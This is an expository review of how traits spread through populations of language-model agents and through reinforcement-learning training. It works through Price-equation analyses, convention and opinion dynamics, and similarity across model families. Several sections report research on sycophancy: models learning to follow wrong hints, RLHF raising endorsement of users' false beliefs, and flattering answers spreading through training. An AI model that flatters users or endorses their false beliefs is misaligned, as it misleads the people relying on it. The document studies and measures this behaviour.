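This last possibility is serious for flattery, because flattery is usually explained by human raters preferring agreeable answers, and a chain of frozen models has no raters. Even if flattery did not increase in such a chain, training on ratings could still rebuild it in every new model. A better experiment would start with one plain and one flattering model, train exactly one successor to each on ratings of its answers, and continue for several generations. If both lines reached the same rate of agreement with wrong claims, the ratings would be enough to produce that rate, whether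 or not users and developers also favour flattering models.

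## Agent populations, experiments in which selection can be switched on

In a population of language-model agents, unlike in a transmission chain, some agents can have more successors than others. An agent here is a copy of a language model with its own instructions and sometimes a memory of past events. The experimenter chooses which agents to copy, for example the most successful ones or a random few. She can pass on their instructions word for word or have a model rewrite them, and she can start with a trait in one agent or in nearly all of them. Nobody can do any of this with commercial assistants. But all the agents in such a population usually run on the same frozen model, so their instructions or opinions evolve but their weights do not.

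### Cooperation in the Donor Game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had populations of 12 agents play the Donor Game, in which players can help strangers who will never repay them directly. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each round the agents meet in pairs, and one agent gives away as much as it likes while the other receives twice that amount. Everyone gets richer if everyone gives, but an agent does even better if it keeps its own units while others give. Before giving, an agent learns what share the recipient gave away in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner had given before that, going back up to three rounds, so it can refuse to help agents that gave little.

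After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stay in the population and keep their strategies, and the other six drop out. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each adapts those strategies into one of its own. A run lasts ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran this five times with each of three models. Average wealth grew over the generations only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations grew richer for a while and then collapsed, and all five GPT-4o populations became slightly poorer. In the three Claude runs that succeeded, the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start at some minimum level, though five runs are a small sample for locating a threshold.

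The survival rule was the same for all three models, so it can't by itself explain why they differed. To see what it contributed within a run, let *S* be the average share that survivors give away, *D* the share that the discarded agents gave, and *R* the share that the new agents give. The average was (*S* + *D*)/2 and becomes (*S* + *R*)/2, so

**change = (S − D)/2 + (R − S)/2**

The first part is the selection term of the Price equation and the second is the transmission term. If survivors give 52%, discarded agents 48% and new agents 56%, the average rises from 50% to 54%. The survival rule and the rewriting each account for 2 points of that rise.

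Vallinder and Hughes published the donations for the best run of each model. Survivors were more generous than discarded agents in six generations of the Claude run but in only two of the GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes describe this effect in the Claude run as quite weak. New agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from in the Claude run, and less generous in the GPT-4o run. This suggests that rewriting caused much of the change in generosity, but Vallinder and Hughes call the evidence anecdotal and say they did not test for it properly.

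An agent's generosity depends partly on its partners. A typical early Claude strategy was to give the average of what the recipient and its two predecessors had given. An agent with this strategy gives more when its partners are generous, and the formula would count the increase as transmission even though the strategy hasn't changed. Vallinder and Hughes therefore suggest testing new agents against a fixed set of partners.

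### A market with and without selection

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added a control without selection. The populations had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent answered one arithmetic question per round for 25 rounds and earned 100 units per answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500 units, and in another each token (a word or piece of a word) of output cost 1 unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a model rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents to create a replacement. The neutral control had no money. Two random agents left each round, and the model rewrote the prompts of random parents to replace them. The agents had no memory and never learned the payment rules, so they could not adapt on purpose.

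The averages over ten runs of each condition were:

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection may not explain the whole 57-point rise in accuracy in the first market, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where nobody selected anything. The neutral rise apparently happened because rewritten prompts tended to elicit longer working. It is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), so its size is uncertain. Accuracy was still significantly higher in the first market than in the neutral condition, but token use was not.

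Subtracting the neutral rise from the rise in the accuracy market probably underestimates selection. The model rewrote about 48 prompts per run in the neutral condition but only about 19 in the accuracy market, where few agents went bankrupt, so any bias in rewriting had less effect there. The token market gives a clearer result because it had about as many replacements as the neutral condition, and selection pushed both traits in the opposite direction from rewriting.

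The token market also produced hitchhiking. The market did not penalize wrong answers, yet accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. A researcher who tracked only accuracy would find that inaccurate agents left more descendants, and might wrongly conclude that the market rewarded mistakes.

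### Conventions without a survival rule

Some experiments with agent populations have no selection among agents. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied the *naming game* in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In this game, random pairs of agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five games and does not know that it belongs to a larger group. In populations of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from, all the agents soon used the same letter.

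Flint Ashery and colleagues then offered only Q and M. In all four models, agents with empty memories chose the two letters about equally often, with no significant preference. But all 40 populations of Llama 3 70B, all 40 of Llama 3.1 70B and 36 of 40 of Llama 2 70B settled on M. The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less convincing. In that model 26 of 40 populations settled on M, and a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

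The bias developed as agents accumulated memories. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch, which treats the letters equally. But by the third game, they responded differently to histories that were mirror images. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Overall, 56% of agents chose M in their third game, and every further match on M reinforced the lead. Testing models one at a time with no history would have missed this. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction can also amplify or override individual agents' existing preferences, and that the outcome depends on group size.

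Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. They started with a population that agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The table gives the smallest number that succeeded, with its ratio to the population size:

| Model and population size | Against the letter the model favours | Against the other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 48 agents | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
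| Llama 3.1 70B, 24 agents | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24 agents | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B, 24 agents | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero for Llama 3.1 means that populations that started in agreement on Q switched to M without any committed agents. Simple attraction predicts this, since a constant pull towards M should bring every population to M. With the other three models, populations stayed on whichever option they started with, Q or M. The growth model for attraction doesn't fit this result, because in that model M would appear even where nobody used it. A constant advantage for M doesn't fit either, because a single committed agent would then usually be enough to start its spread. Claude populations needed five committed agents to switch in either direction.

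Conformity fits the result, with the pull towards a letter depending on how many agents already use it. This produces two attractors, and the starting frequency determines which one a population reaches. Failure to converge is therefore evidence against a single attractor, but it isn't evidence that some agents had more successors, because no agent in this game had any. We could still describe the result as selection if we counted uses of letters instead of agents, since matching letters get repeated and the others disappear.

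Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing what they have read about such games. They gave 14 models the rules, and most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice was best. They also argue that consensus is trivial because the simulation makes agents keep the last matched word. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that if agents locked in their first success, different pairs would settle on different letters and the population would not reach general agreement. They add that a model following a known script would not abandon an established convention when a minority pushed for another. Prior knowledge could well explain part of why the populations agree,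 but it is a much less plausible explanation for why Llama 3.1 abandons Q for M.

### Opinions that depend on the starting majority

Whether populations of the same model reach the same opinion from every starting point can depend on the trait. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave populations of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. At each step one agent saw what all the others supported and stated its own choice. Populations of Gemma 3 27B always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting majority. When the choice was between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex, balanced Gemma populations settled on self-identification, but nearly all that began with 10% support for it settled on classification by biological sex. Llama 3.1 8B populations settled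 on self-identification from every starting point.

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and found that one formula fitted almost all the results. Let *m* be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. The probability that an agent chooses A is

**P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]**

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The parameter *β* measures conformity, and *h* measures the model's own bias towards A. If *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.1, a large population that starts with more than about 40% support for A ends with 99%, while one that starts below 40% ends with about 3%. If *h* = 0.4, every population ends with more than 99%, because at this level of conformity two end states are possible only when the bias is weaker than about 0.27.

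For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region with two possible end states, and for ChatGPT about 30% did, so starting frequency could affect the outcome for many pairs but far from all. Temporary pressure can also have permanent effects. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported classification by sex and later removed them, the other 50 kept the new opinion. On the energy question, the population returned to its original view even after 225 agents with a fixed opposing view had been present.

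Conformity was much weaker in a study in which agents wrote posts to each other. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, ran networks of 30 agents on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. Each agent started with an assigned stance on climate change, vaccines or gun control and saw only some of the others' posts. Probine and colleagues scored the opinion in each post and compared formulas for predicting the next score. A standard formula, extended with a bias term, is

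**next opinion = λ₁ × (average of own and neighbours' opinions) + λ₂ × (starting opinion) + λ₃ × b**

The weights add up to 1, and *b* is a fixed opinion that all agents drift towards. Including *b* reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81–88% for Llama and 56–66% for Qwen. It also reduced the error for Gemma, except on climate change, where the formula was already accurate without it. Extra weight on like-minded neighbours made almost no difference, and the weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04.

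For Llama on gun control, the starting opinion had a weight of 0.038 and the bias a weight of 0.289, and *b* was 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1. The fitted formula would bring all agents to about 0.63 if they all began at −1, and to about 0.87 if they all began at +1. Most of the initial difference disappears, as it should under attraction. But the formula cannot represent a tipping point, so it would miss two end states of the kind De Marzo and colleagues found. Probine and colleagues also caution that *b* may partly reflect the prompts or the method of scoring posts, not only the model's own opinion.

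A weak bias in each agent may be enough to spread a trait to nearly all of them, provided that they imitate each other. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) studied debates in which agents answer a question, see each other's answers and answer again. When ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended investments at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random, they agreed on a portfolio tilted towards US stocks within one or two rounds. At higher temperatures the initial bias grew less. Okawa then set the bias directly by making one of two neutral symbols slightly more likely. Weak biases again became near-unanimous choices at low temperature, as an equation similar to the one above predicts. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek reached weaker consensus than groups of three copies of one model.

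### The two-by-two experiment

To separate the survival rule from the rewriting, an experimenter could run four versions of one population. She would copy either the most successful agents or randomly chosen ones, and pass on their instructions either verbatim or rewritten by a model. Suppose that generous agents leave 1.5 successors for each one that a stingy agent leaves, and that rewriting moves the share of generous agents a fifth of the way towards 60% in every generation. After ten generations, the expected shares are:

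| Who gets copied | How | Started at 10% generous | Started at 90% generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | Verbatim | 10% | 90% |
| Successful agents | Verbatim | 87% | nearly 100% |
| Random agents | Rewritten | 55% | 63% |
| Successful agents | Rewritten | 80% | 82% |

With random verbatim copying, only chance changes the population. The figures are averages over many runs, and single runs will drift until generosity disappears or takes over. When successful agents are copied verbatim, no strategy can appear that wasn't in the first generation. Random copying with rewriting shows the pull of the model alone, which should be the same whether the game rewards generosity or punishes it. With both selection and rewriting, generosity settles between 60% and 100%. The two effects are not additive. From a 10% start, selection alone raises generosity by 77 points and rewriting alone by 45,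 but together they raise it by only 70.

In three of the four versions, populations that began far apart end up fairly close together, so convergence reveals an attractor only under random copying with rewriting. If conformity matters, as in the naming game, the populations could also end far apart in that version, and the experimenter would need to test several starting shares to find the tipping point.

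Apparently nobody has run all four versions. Pilgrim and colleagues ran the two with rewriting, and a verbatim version of their market would show how much of the accuracy gain was possible with the 20 initial prompts alone. Engineers who use language models to improve programs have also compared parents chosen by success with parents chosen at random, but they measured task scores and always rewrote the programs. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), choosing parents by fitness beat random search at packing circles. In *EvoOtter* (2026), a system that writes software tests worked best when parents were chosen by test score, but random choice slightly outperformed choice by a language model. According to *Beneath the Surface* (2026), the rules of three systems for improving agents picked the best of four parents less often than chance in at least one comparison. A rule meant to copy success may therefore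 exert little selection, so the experimenter should check that the chosen parents differ from the rest in the trait.

For the Donor Game, the published donations suggest that random copying with rewriting would still make Claude populations more generous and GPT-4o populations less so. If Claude's generosity rose only when successful agents were copied, the survival rule would be the cause. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents that the best half would survive, and told new agents that the advice came from the best performers. Both statements would be false under random copying, but changing them in only some versions would alter more than who gets copied, so it would be simpler to remove them from all four versions.

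## Measuring selection inside a training run

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, unlike the agent experiments. The model writes several answers to each question, a scoring rule gives each answer a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Answers compete for probability much as agents compete for successors. The people running the training can save the model after every update, so their records can be complete.

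In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) used such records to study traits that are not part of the reward. They trained their models with GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question.

### How an answer can have fitness

The population here consists of question–answer pairs, not models. A pair's fitness, written ω, is the factor by which one update changes its probability:

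**ω = probability after the update / probability before it**

An answer whose probability rises from 2% to 3% has a fitness of 1.5. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average fitness is 1 and drops out of the Price equation. Let *s* be the trait score, for example 1 for an answer that opens with a compliment and 0 for any other. The average trait level *T* then changes by

**ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)**

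Suppose that a model's answers to a maths question fall into four kinds, and that one update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and of every wrong answer by 0.5:

| Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a compliment | 30% | 45% |
| Correct, without | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong, with a compliment | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong, without | 40% | 20% |

The share of answers with a compliment rises from 40% to 50%, although the reward depends only on correctness. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which accounts for the whole rise. Compliments become more common along with correct answers because 60% of the correct answers contain one and only 20% of the wrong answers do. If they had been equally common in both groups, their share would have stayed at 40%.

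The transmission term is zero for any trait of the text itself. Whether a given answer contains a compliment doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, so Δ*s* is always zero and every change counts as selection.

This follows from the choice of population and would hold for any kind of training. If a company removed the compliments by fine-tuning its model on handwritten examples, the whole change would still be in the selection term, even though no answers had competed for a reward. The same is true of two unrelated models, as long as each gives every possible answer some probability. The entire difference in how much they flatter is then the covariance between how flattering an answer is and the ratio of the probabilities the two models give it. So a zero transmission term here is not evidence against attraction.

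An answer can also gain probability without having earned a reward. All answers depend on the same weights, so rewarding one changes the probability of many others. Soubki and colleagues measured traits in language models on questions that were not used in training, so the changes they report there come from this kind of generalisation.

### Three experiments

In the simplest experiment, the "model" was a table of 512 questions with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward. Soubki and colleagues gave some answers a trait, which was more common among good answers in some runs and among bad ones in others. The reward never depended on the trait. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. A trait that no answer has at the start can't appear, as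 in the growth model for selection. The table was small enough to calculate the covariance exactly, and the result matched the trait's course.

The next experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, on arithmetic questions such as (36 + 22) × 6, each with four answer options. In five conditions, the questions came with hints such as "My guess is B," which were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. A control condition had no hints. A correct answer earned a reward whether or not it agreed with the hint. All conditions used the same questions, and each had three runs of 100 updates.

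To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues asked each model 512 other questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. The score is how often a model picks a wrong option when the hint is that option, minus how often it picks the same option when the hint is a different one. If a model picks a wrong C 70% of the time when the hint is C and 10% of the time when the hint is A, its score is 0.6. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

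Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. In every condition, the change estimated from the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change.

That agreement is a weaker test than it looks, because for a trait of the text the covariance equals the change by algebra, and any gap comes from sampling error. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, because the runs started from the same model and used the same questions, so the accuracy of the hints must have caused the large differences in sycophancy.

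It is less clear that this was hitchhiking. Soubki and colleagues define a hitchhiker as a trait that the reward does not explicitly target but that spreads or declines as training redistributes probability. Following hints fits that definition, but it differs from the compliments in the example above, which the model could drop without losing any reward. A model that copies hints that are right 75% of the time earns a reward 75% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Answers could be at most 16 tokens long, which left little room to show any working, so copying was probably the easiest way to earn rewards. Training therefore favoured copying directly. Only the copying of wrong hints was a side effect, because a model that copies every hint doesn't distinguish wrong ones from right ones.

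One of the paper's animal examples has a similar problem. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and Soubki and colleagues present these as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. But in 1982 Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails by gluing on feathers, and those males mated more successfully. The paper's other example fits better. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails.

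In the last experiment, the traits were features inside a model. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the activity in one layer of a network into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on maths word problems for 20 updates and tracked 15 of the 32,768 features in layer 12. At the start, five of these were associated with correct answers, five with wrong answers, and five with neither. An answer's trait score for a feature was that feature's highest activity anywhere in the answer.

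For such a trait, the transmission term can matter, because the same text may activate a feature differently once the weights have changed. To prevent this, Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers after layer 12. The Price estimates then matched the measured changes with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02 (a slope of 1 would mean the sizes agreed exactly). Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers less active. Both trends levelled off after three to five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving.

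When Soubki and colleagues trained all the layers instead, selection and transmission sometimes opposed each other. For example, feature 27505 was associated with correct answers, but its average activity fell by about 0.05 over the first three updates. Selection raised it by about 0.10, because answers that activated the feature became more probable. Transmission lowered it by about 0.15, because any given answer now activated it less. The same thing happened in all three runs.

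This kind of transmission can appear even when the trait itself has not weakened, because training may have changed how the network represents the concept, so that the fixed feature picks up less of it.

### Accounting without forecasting

Soubki and colleagues caution that their method accounts for changes but does not forecast them. Calculating an answer's fitness requires the updated model, and by then the trait can be measured directly. For a trait of the text, the covariance therefore gives no more information about how far the trait has moved than testing for it before and after training. For an early warning, a developer could check the correlation between the trait and the reward before training starts. In the experiment with internal features, this correlation generally predicted the direction of the change, but not its size or the point at which it would stop.

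A forecast requires an assumption about how training turns rewards into probabilities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from human rankings of answers. It treats training as maximising this reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. A parameter β sets how strongly training pushes towards high-reward answers. The well-known solution to this kind of problem multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

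Suppose 10% of a model's answers endorse a user's false belief, and the reward model scores these answers one point higher than all others. The share of endorsing answers then rises to 23% if β is 1, to 45% if β is 2 and to 86% if β is 4. This is the growth model for selection, with *e*^β in place of 1 + *s*. Real training may stop well short of this solution, so the figures are only rough forecasts.

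Selection among answers doesn't require training. The same paper describes a procedure that draws several answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest reward. If endorsing answers always score highest, an endorsement rate of 10% rises to 34% with four draws and 81% with sixteen.

The Price estimates for internal features also become unreliable when a model changes a lot between measurements. During the first three updates of the all-layers runs, a few answers gained so much probability that 512 sampled answers carried only as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. Soubki and colleagues repeated the measurement with fresh samples from both versions of the model, which confirmed the opposing signs for feature 27505, but the selection term for one control feature changed sign in one run. Successive commercial models probably differ much more than two versions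 of a model that are three updates apart.

The experiments used small models and short runs, and tracked only one undesirable behaviour, copying hints. Soubki and colleagues suggest that hitchhiking could also contribute to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly in general. They did not test this, or their proposed remedy of lowering the reward for answers that show an unwanted trait.

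### Selection at one level, transformation at another

Selection among answers inside a training run looks like transformation to somebody who compares whole models. Suppose that two companies each have one assistant, and that 20% of one assistant's answers and 50% of the other's are flattering. Each company trains one successor from its assistant's weights, and the training quadruples the odds of a flattering answer. The successors flatter in 50% and 80% of their answers, so the average has risen from 35% to 65%. How much of this was selection depends on which population we choose:

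| Population | Fitness | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, within each training run | Change in probability | +30 points | 0 |
| Models, from one version to the next | Number of successors | 0 | +30 points |

Both rows are correct. If the companies repeat this training for two more generations, the assistants will flatter in 94% and then 98% of their answers. Someone comparing the models would see an attractor near 100%, and it is one by the definition used here. Selection among answers can therefore produce attraction between models.

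One calculation can cover both selection among models and selection among answers. A model's shift from one version to the next is a change in an average over answers, so the Price equation can split it again. Frank includes a recursive form of the equation for systems that learn at more than one level. If the more flattering assistant has two successors instead of one, the new average is 70%, a rise of 35 points. Selection among models accounts for 5 of those points. The other 30 are transmission between models, all of which comes from selection among answers.

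Researchers disagree about which of these processes to compare with evolution. Dalla Riva counts training as development and explicitly avoids claiming that a single run obeys the Price equation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly compares gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, to the development of one organism, and choices by developers, consumers and regulators to the forces of evolution.

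On the other side, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies useful patterns of weights. It also cites a result that a simple form of reinforcement learning approaches the replicator dynamics, an equation from evolutionary game theory in which types with above-average payoffs become more common. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) takes a middle position, accepting that variation and selection occur inside a network but distinguishing them from evolution in a population of whole systems.

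The hitchhiking experiments can't settle whether training is more like selection or development, because the Price equation holds for any defined population, even a grocer's apples. Training resembles development because one set of weights determines the probabilities of all the answers, so they don't reproduce independently. It also resembles selection, because rewards can act only on answers that the model already gives. Each run with arithmetic hints sampled 12,800 answers for training, so a kind of answer with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly never have earned a reward. It could have become more common only by generalisation from other answers.

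One of Dalla Riva's experiments with tiny transformers shows how to distinguish the effects of training from those of selection among models. Each model had a heritable "recipe", the fraction of its training code that contained brackets. Models trained without brackets could not tell valid code from code with shuffled brackets, and this ability improved as the fraction rose. When models reproduced according to this ability, the population's average fraction rose from 0.47 to 0.89 over 25 generations. Training explains why a model with a given recipe could recognise valid code, and selection explains why recipes with many brackets became common.

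Selection may also happen at further levels inside a model. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes reinforcement learning as selecting cognitive patterns, such as motivations, and predicts that models will have patterns whose effects on behaviour cause training to reinforce them. Selection among these patterns is harder to measure than selection among answers. In the arithmetic experiment, a disposition to agree with users and a rule of thumb that hints are usually right would have produced the same answers and earned the same rewards, so counting answers can't show which of the two spread.

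A claim that selection spread a trait should therefore name the population, the measure of fitness and the period. For the two assistants, one such claim would be that selection among answers, with change in probability as fitness, accounts for the whole rise in flattery during training. Another would be that selection among released models, with number of successors as fitness, accounts for none of the rise between the two versions.

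The remedy also depends on the level of selection. Here selection took place among answers, so the remedy is to stop flattering answers from earning higher rewards. Withdrawing the more flattering assistant would not help, because the other would still reach 94% with the same training. The arithmetic experiment supports this, since the same reward rule produced almost no copying of wrong hints when the training hints were no better than guesses.

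## Similar traits in independently developed model families

Outsiders rarely see a company's training runs, but anyone can put the same question to finished models from several companies and compare the answers. If the answers share a trait, it is tempting to conclude that training rebuilds it in every family. But at least five causes could produce the same similarity. Take two companies whose assistants both like to compare time to a river:

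| Cause | How both assistants got the habit | Where the similarity should shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Shared learning biases | Any network that learns to predict text comes to favour the most common comparison | Nowhere, as long as the models learn in the same way |
| Shared data | Both companies train on the same web pages or human ratings | Between models trained on different data |
| Borrowing | One company trains on the other's answers | Between models whose training data are older than the other company's assistant |
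| Common descent | Both companies start from the weights of one base model | Between models trained separately from scratch |
| Selection by the same market or benchmarks | Both companies drop models that use other comparisons, because users or tests favour the river | Among candidates that the companies discarded |

Shared learning biases and shared data both produce similar traits by attraction, while common descent needs only faithful copying. These causes can combine, as in Mesoudi's simulation, where selection made separate groups alike once a few individuals migrated between them.

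A survey of finished models can't show whether the families ever differed, and families that have always had the same preference haven't converged. The survey also doesn't count descendants, so it can't be used to calculate a selection term.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its re-evaluation

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 25 models each give 50 answers to 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

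Jiang and colleagues found that answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used the words "with bold, eye-catching" to advertise a phone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models gave 1,250 answers that formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". For each request, the 50 answers most similar to one another came from about eight different models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct style.

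Jiang and colleagues did not test what caused the similarity. They mention two possible explanations, shared data pipelines and contamination by synthetic data, the second of which corresponds to borrowing.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found one dominant comparison and many rare ones instead of two clusters. They collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and obtained 2,150 of the original project's answers, which came from 43 open models. A language model labelled what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the original ones. The weaver appeared in 13.6% and 3.3% respectively, and was not the second most common comparison in either set. The two-dimensional plot was misleading, because two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the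 variation in the new data. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics they tried.

The river is therefore an even more dominant shared trait than the original plot suggested, but it is also less surprising. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so each company's models could have learned the comparison from human writing. A rare comparison that recurred in several families would be better evidence of borrowing or common descent. The weaver seemed to be such a comparison until Schaeffer and colleagues counted how often it appeared.

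The similarity scores also need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is only about 0.11. But two answers to the same request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that such pairs, for example a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The scores between models range from 0.71 to 0.82, so they start at about this level.

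Part of the effect remains under the stricter baseline. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Both answers in each of Jiang's pairs came from the same model, so the remaining effect is evidence that individual models repeat themselves, but it doesn't show how alike different developers' models are.

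The figure of eight models per group is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the models were completely interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25. Eight is between that and the minimum of one, but nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 writers who are really different.

The same caution applies to *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026), which reports similarities of 0.78 to 0.88 between all pairs of models that interpreted proverbs, because models that explain the same proverb correctly have to say much the same thing.

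The strength of a shared attractor also depends on the instruction, as it does in the telephone game. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid whatever most language models would write, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%.

### A comparison with human answers

Schaeffer and colleagues also wanted to know how varied people's answers are. They ran a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use it. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a baseline in an existing collection of conversations written by volunteers. They used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, and collected 50 answers to each from 23 open models in five families. The average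 similarities were:

| Pair of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Two answers from one model | 0.857 |
| Answers from two different models | 0.750 |
| Answers from two different people | 0.657 |

Answers from two different models exceeded the human level of similarity by almost half as much as two answers from one model did. The figure for different models includes pairs from the same family, but shared descent doesn't explain the whole gap, since even the least similar pair of families averaged 0.717.

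Model answers were about four times as long as human ones. Davey and colleagues cut answers to 500 characters to check that length did not explain the repetition within a model, but did not repeat this check for pairs of different models. So some of the gap of 0.093 between models and people could come from a shared tendency to write long answers.

In Basque, people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Across languages, the better a model translated into a language, the more it generally repeated itself relative to people. Every pair of models that fell below the human level of similarity included one of two tiny models whose text in other languages broke down into nonsense. If competence makes answers more alike, developers who select models for competence could also spread sameness by hitchhiking. But the study was observational, and richer training data in a language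 could increase both competence and sameness.

### Shared mistakes

Shared correct answers are poor evidence that models have a common origin, because any competent model gives them. Scholars who reconstruct how medieval manuscripts descend from one another look for shared mistakes instead. Multiple-choice tests allow a similar comparison between models, since two models that both get a question wrong may choose the same wrong option or different ones.

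Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers on two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. But the analysis implies that two otherwise average models with neither in common still did so about 40% of the time. Known descent therefore explains only a small part of the agreement. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

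Random choice is a weak baseline here as well, because question writers try to make wrong options tempting. Suppose that on a question with three wrong options, 70% of the models that err choose one option and 15% choose each of the others. Two models that err independently will then choose the same wrong option 53.5% of the time, which is close to the 60% on Helm. Similarly, a copying mistake that any scribe might make is poor evidence that two manuscripts share an ancestor. Human test-takers' wrong answers to the same questions would be a fairer baseline.

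*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions in one benchmark that all 37 models tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. Such near-unanimous "errors" could also mean that the answer key is wrong.

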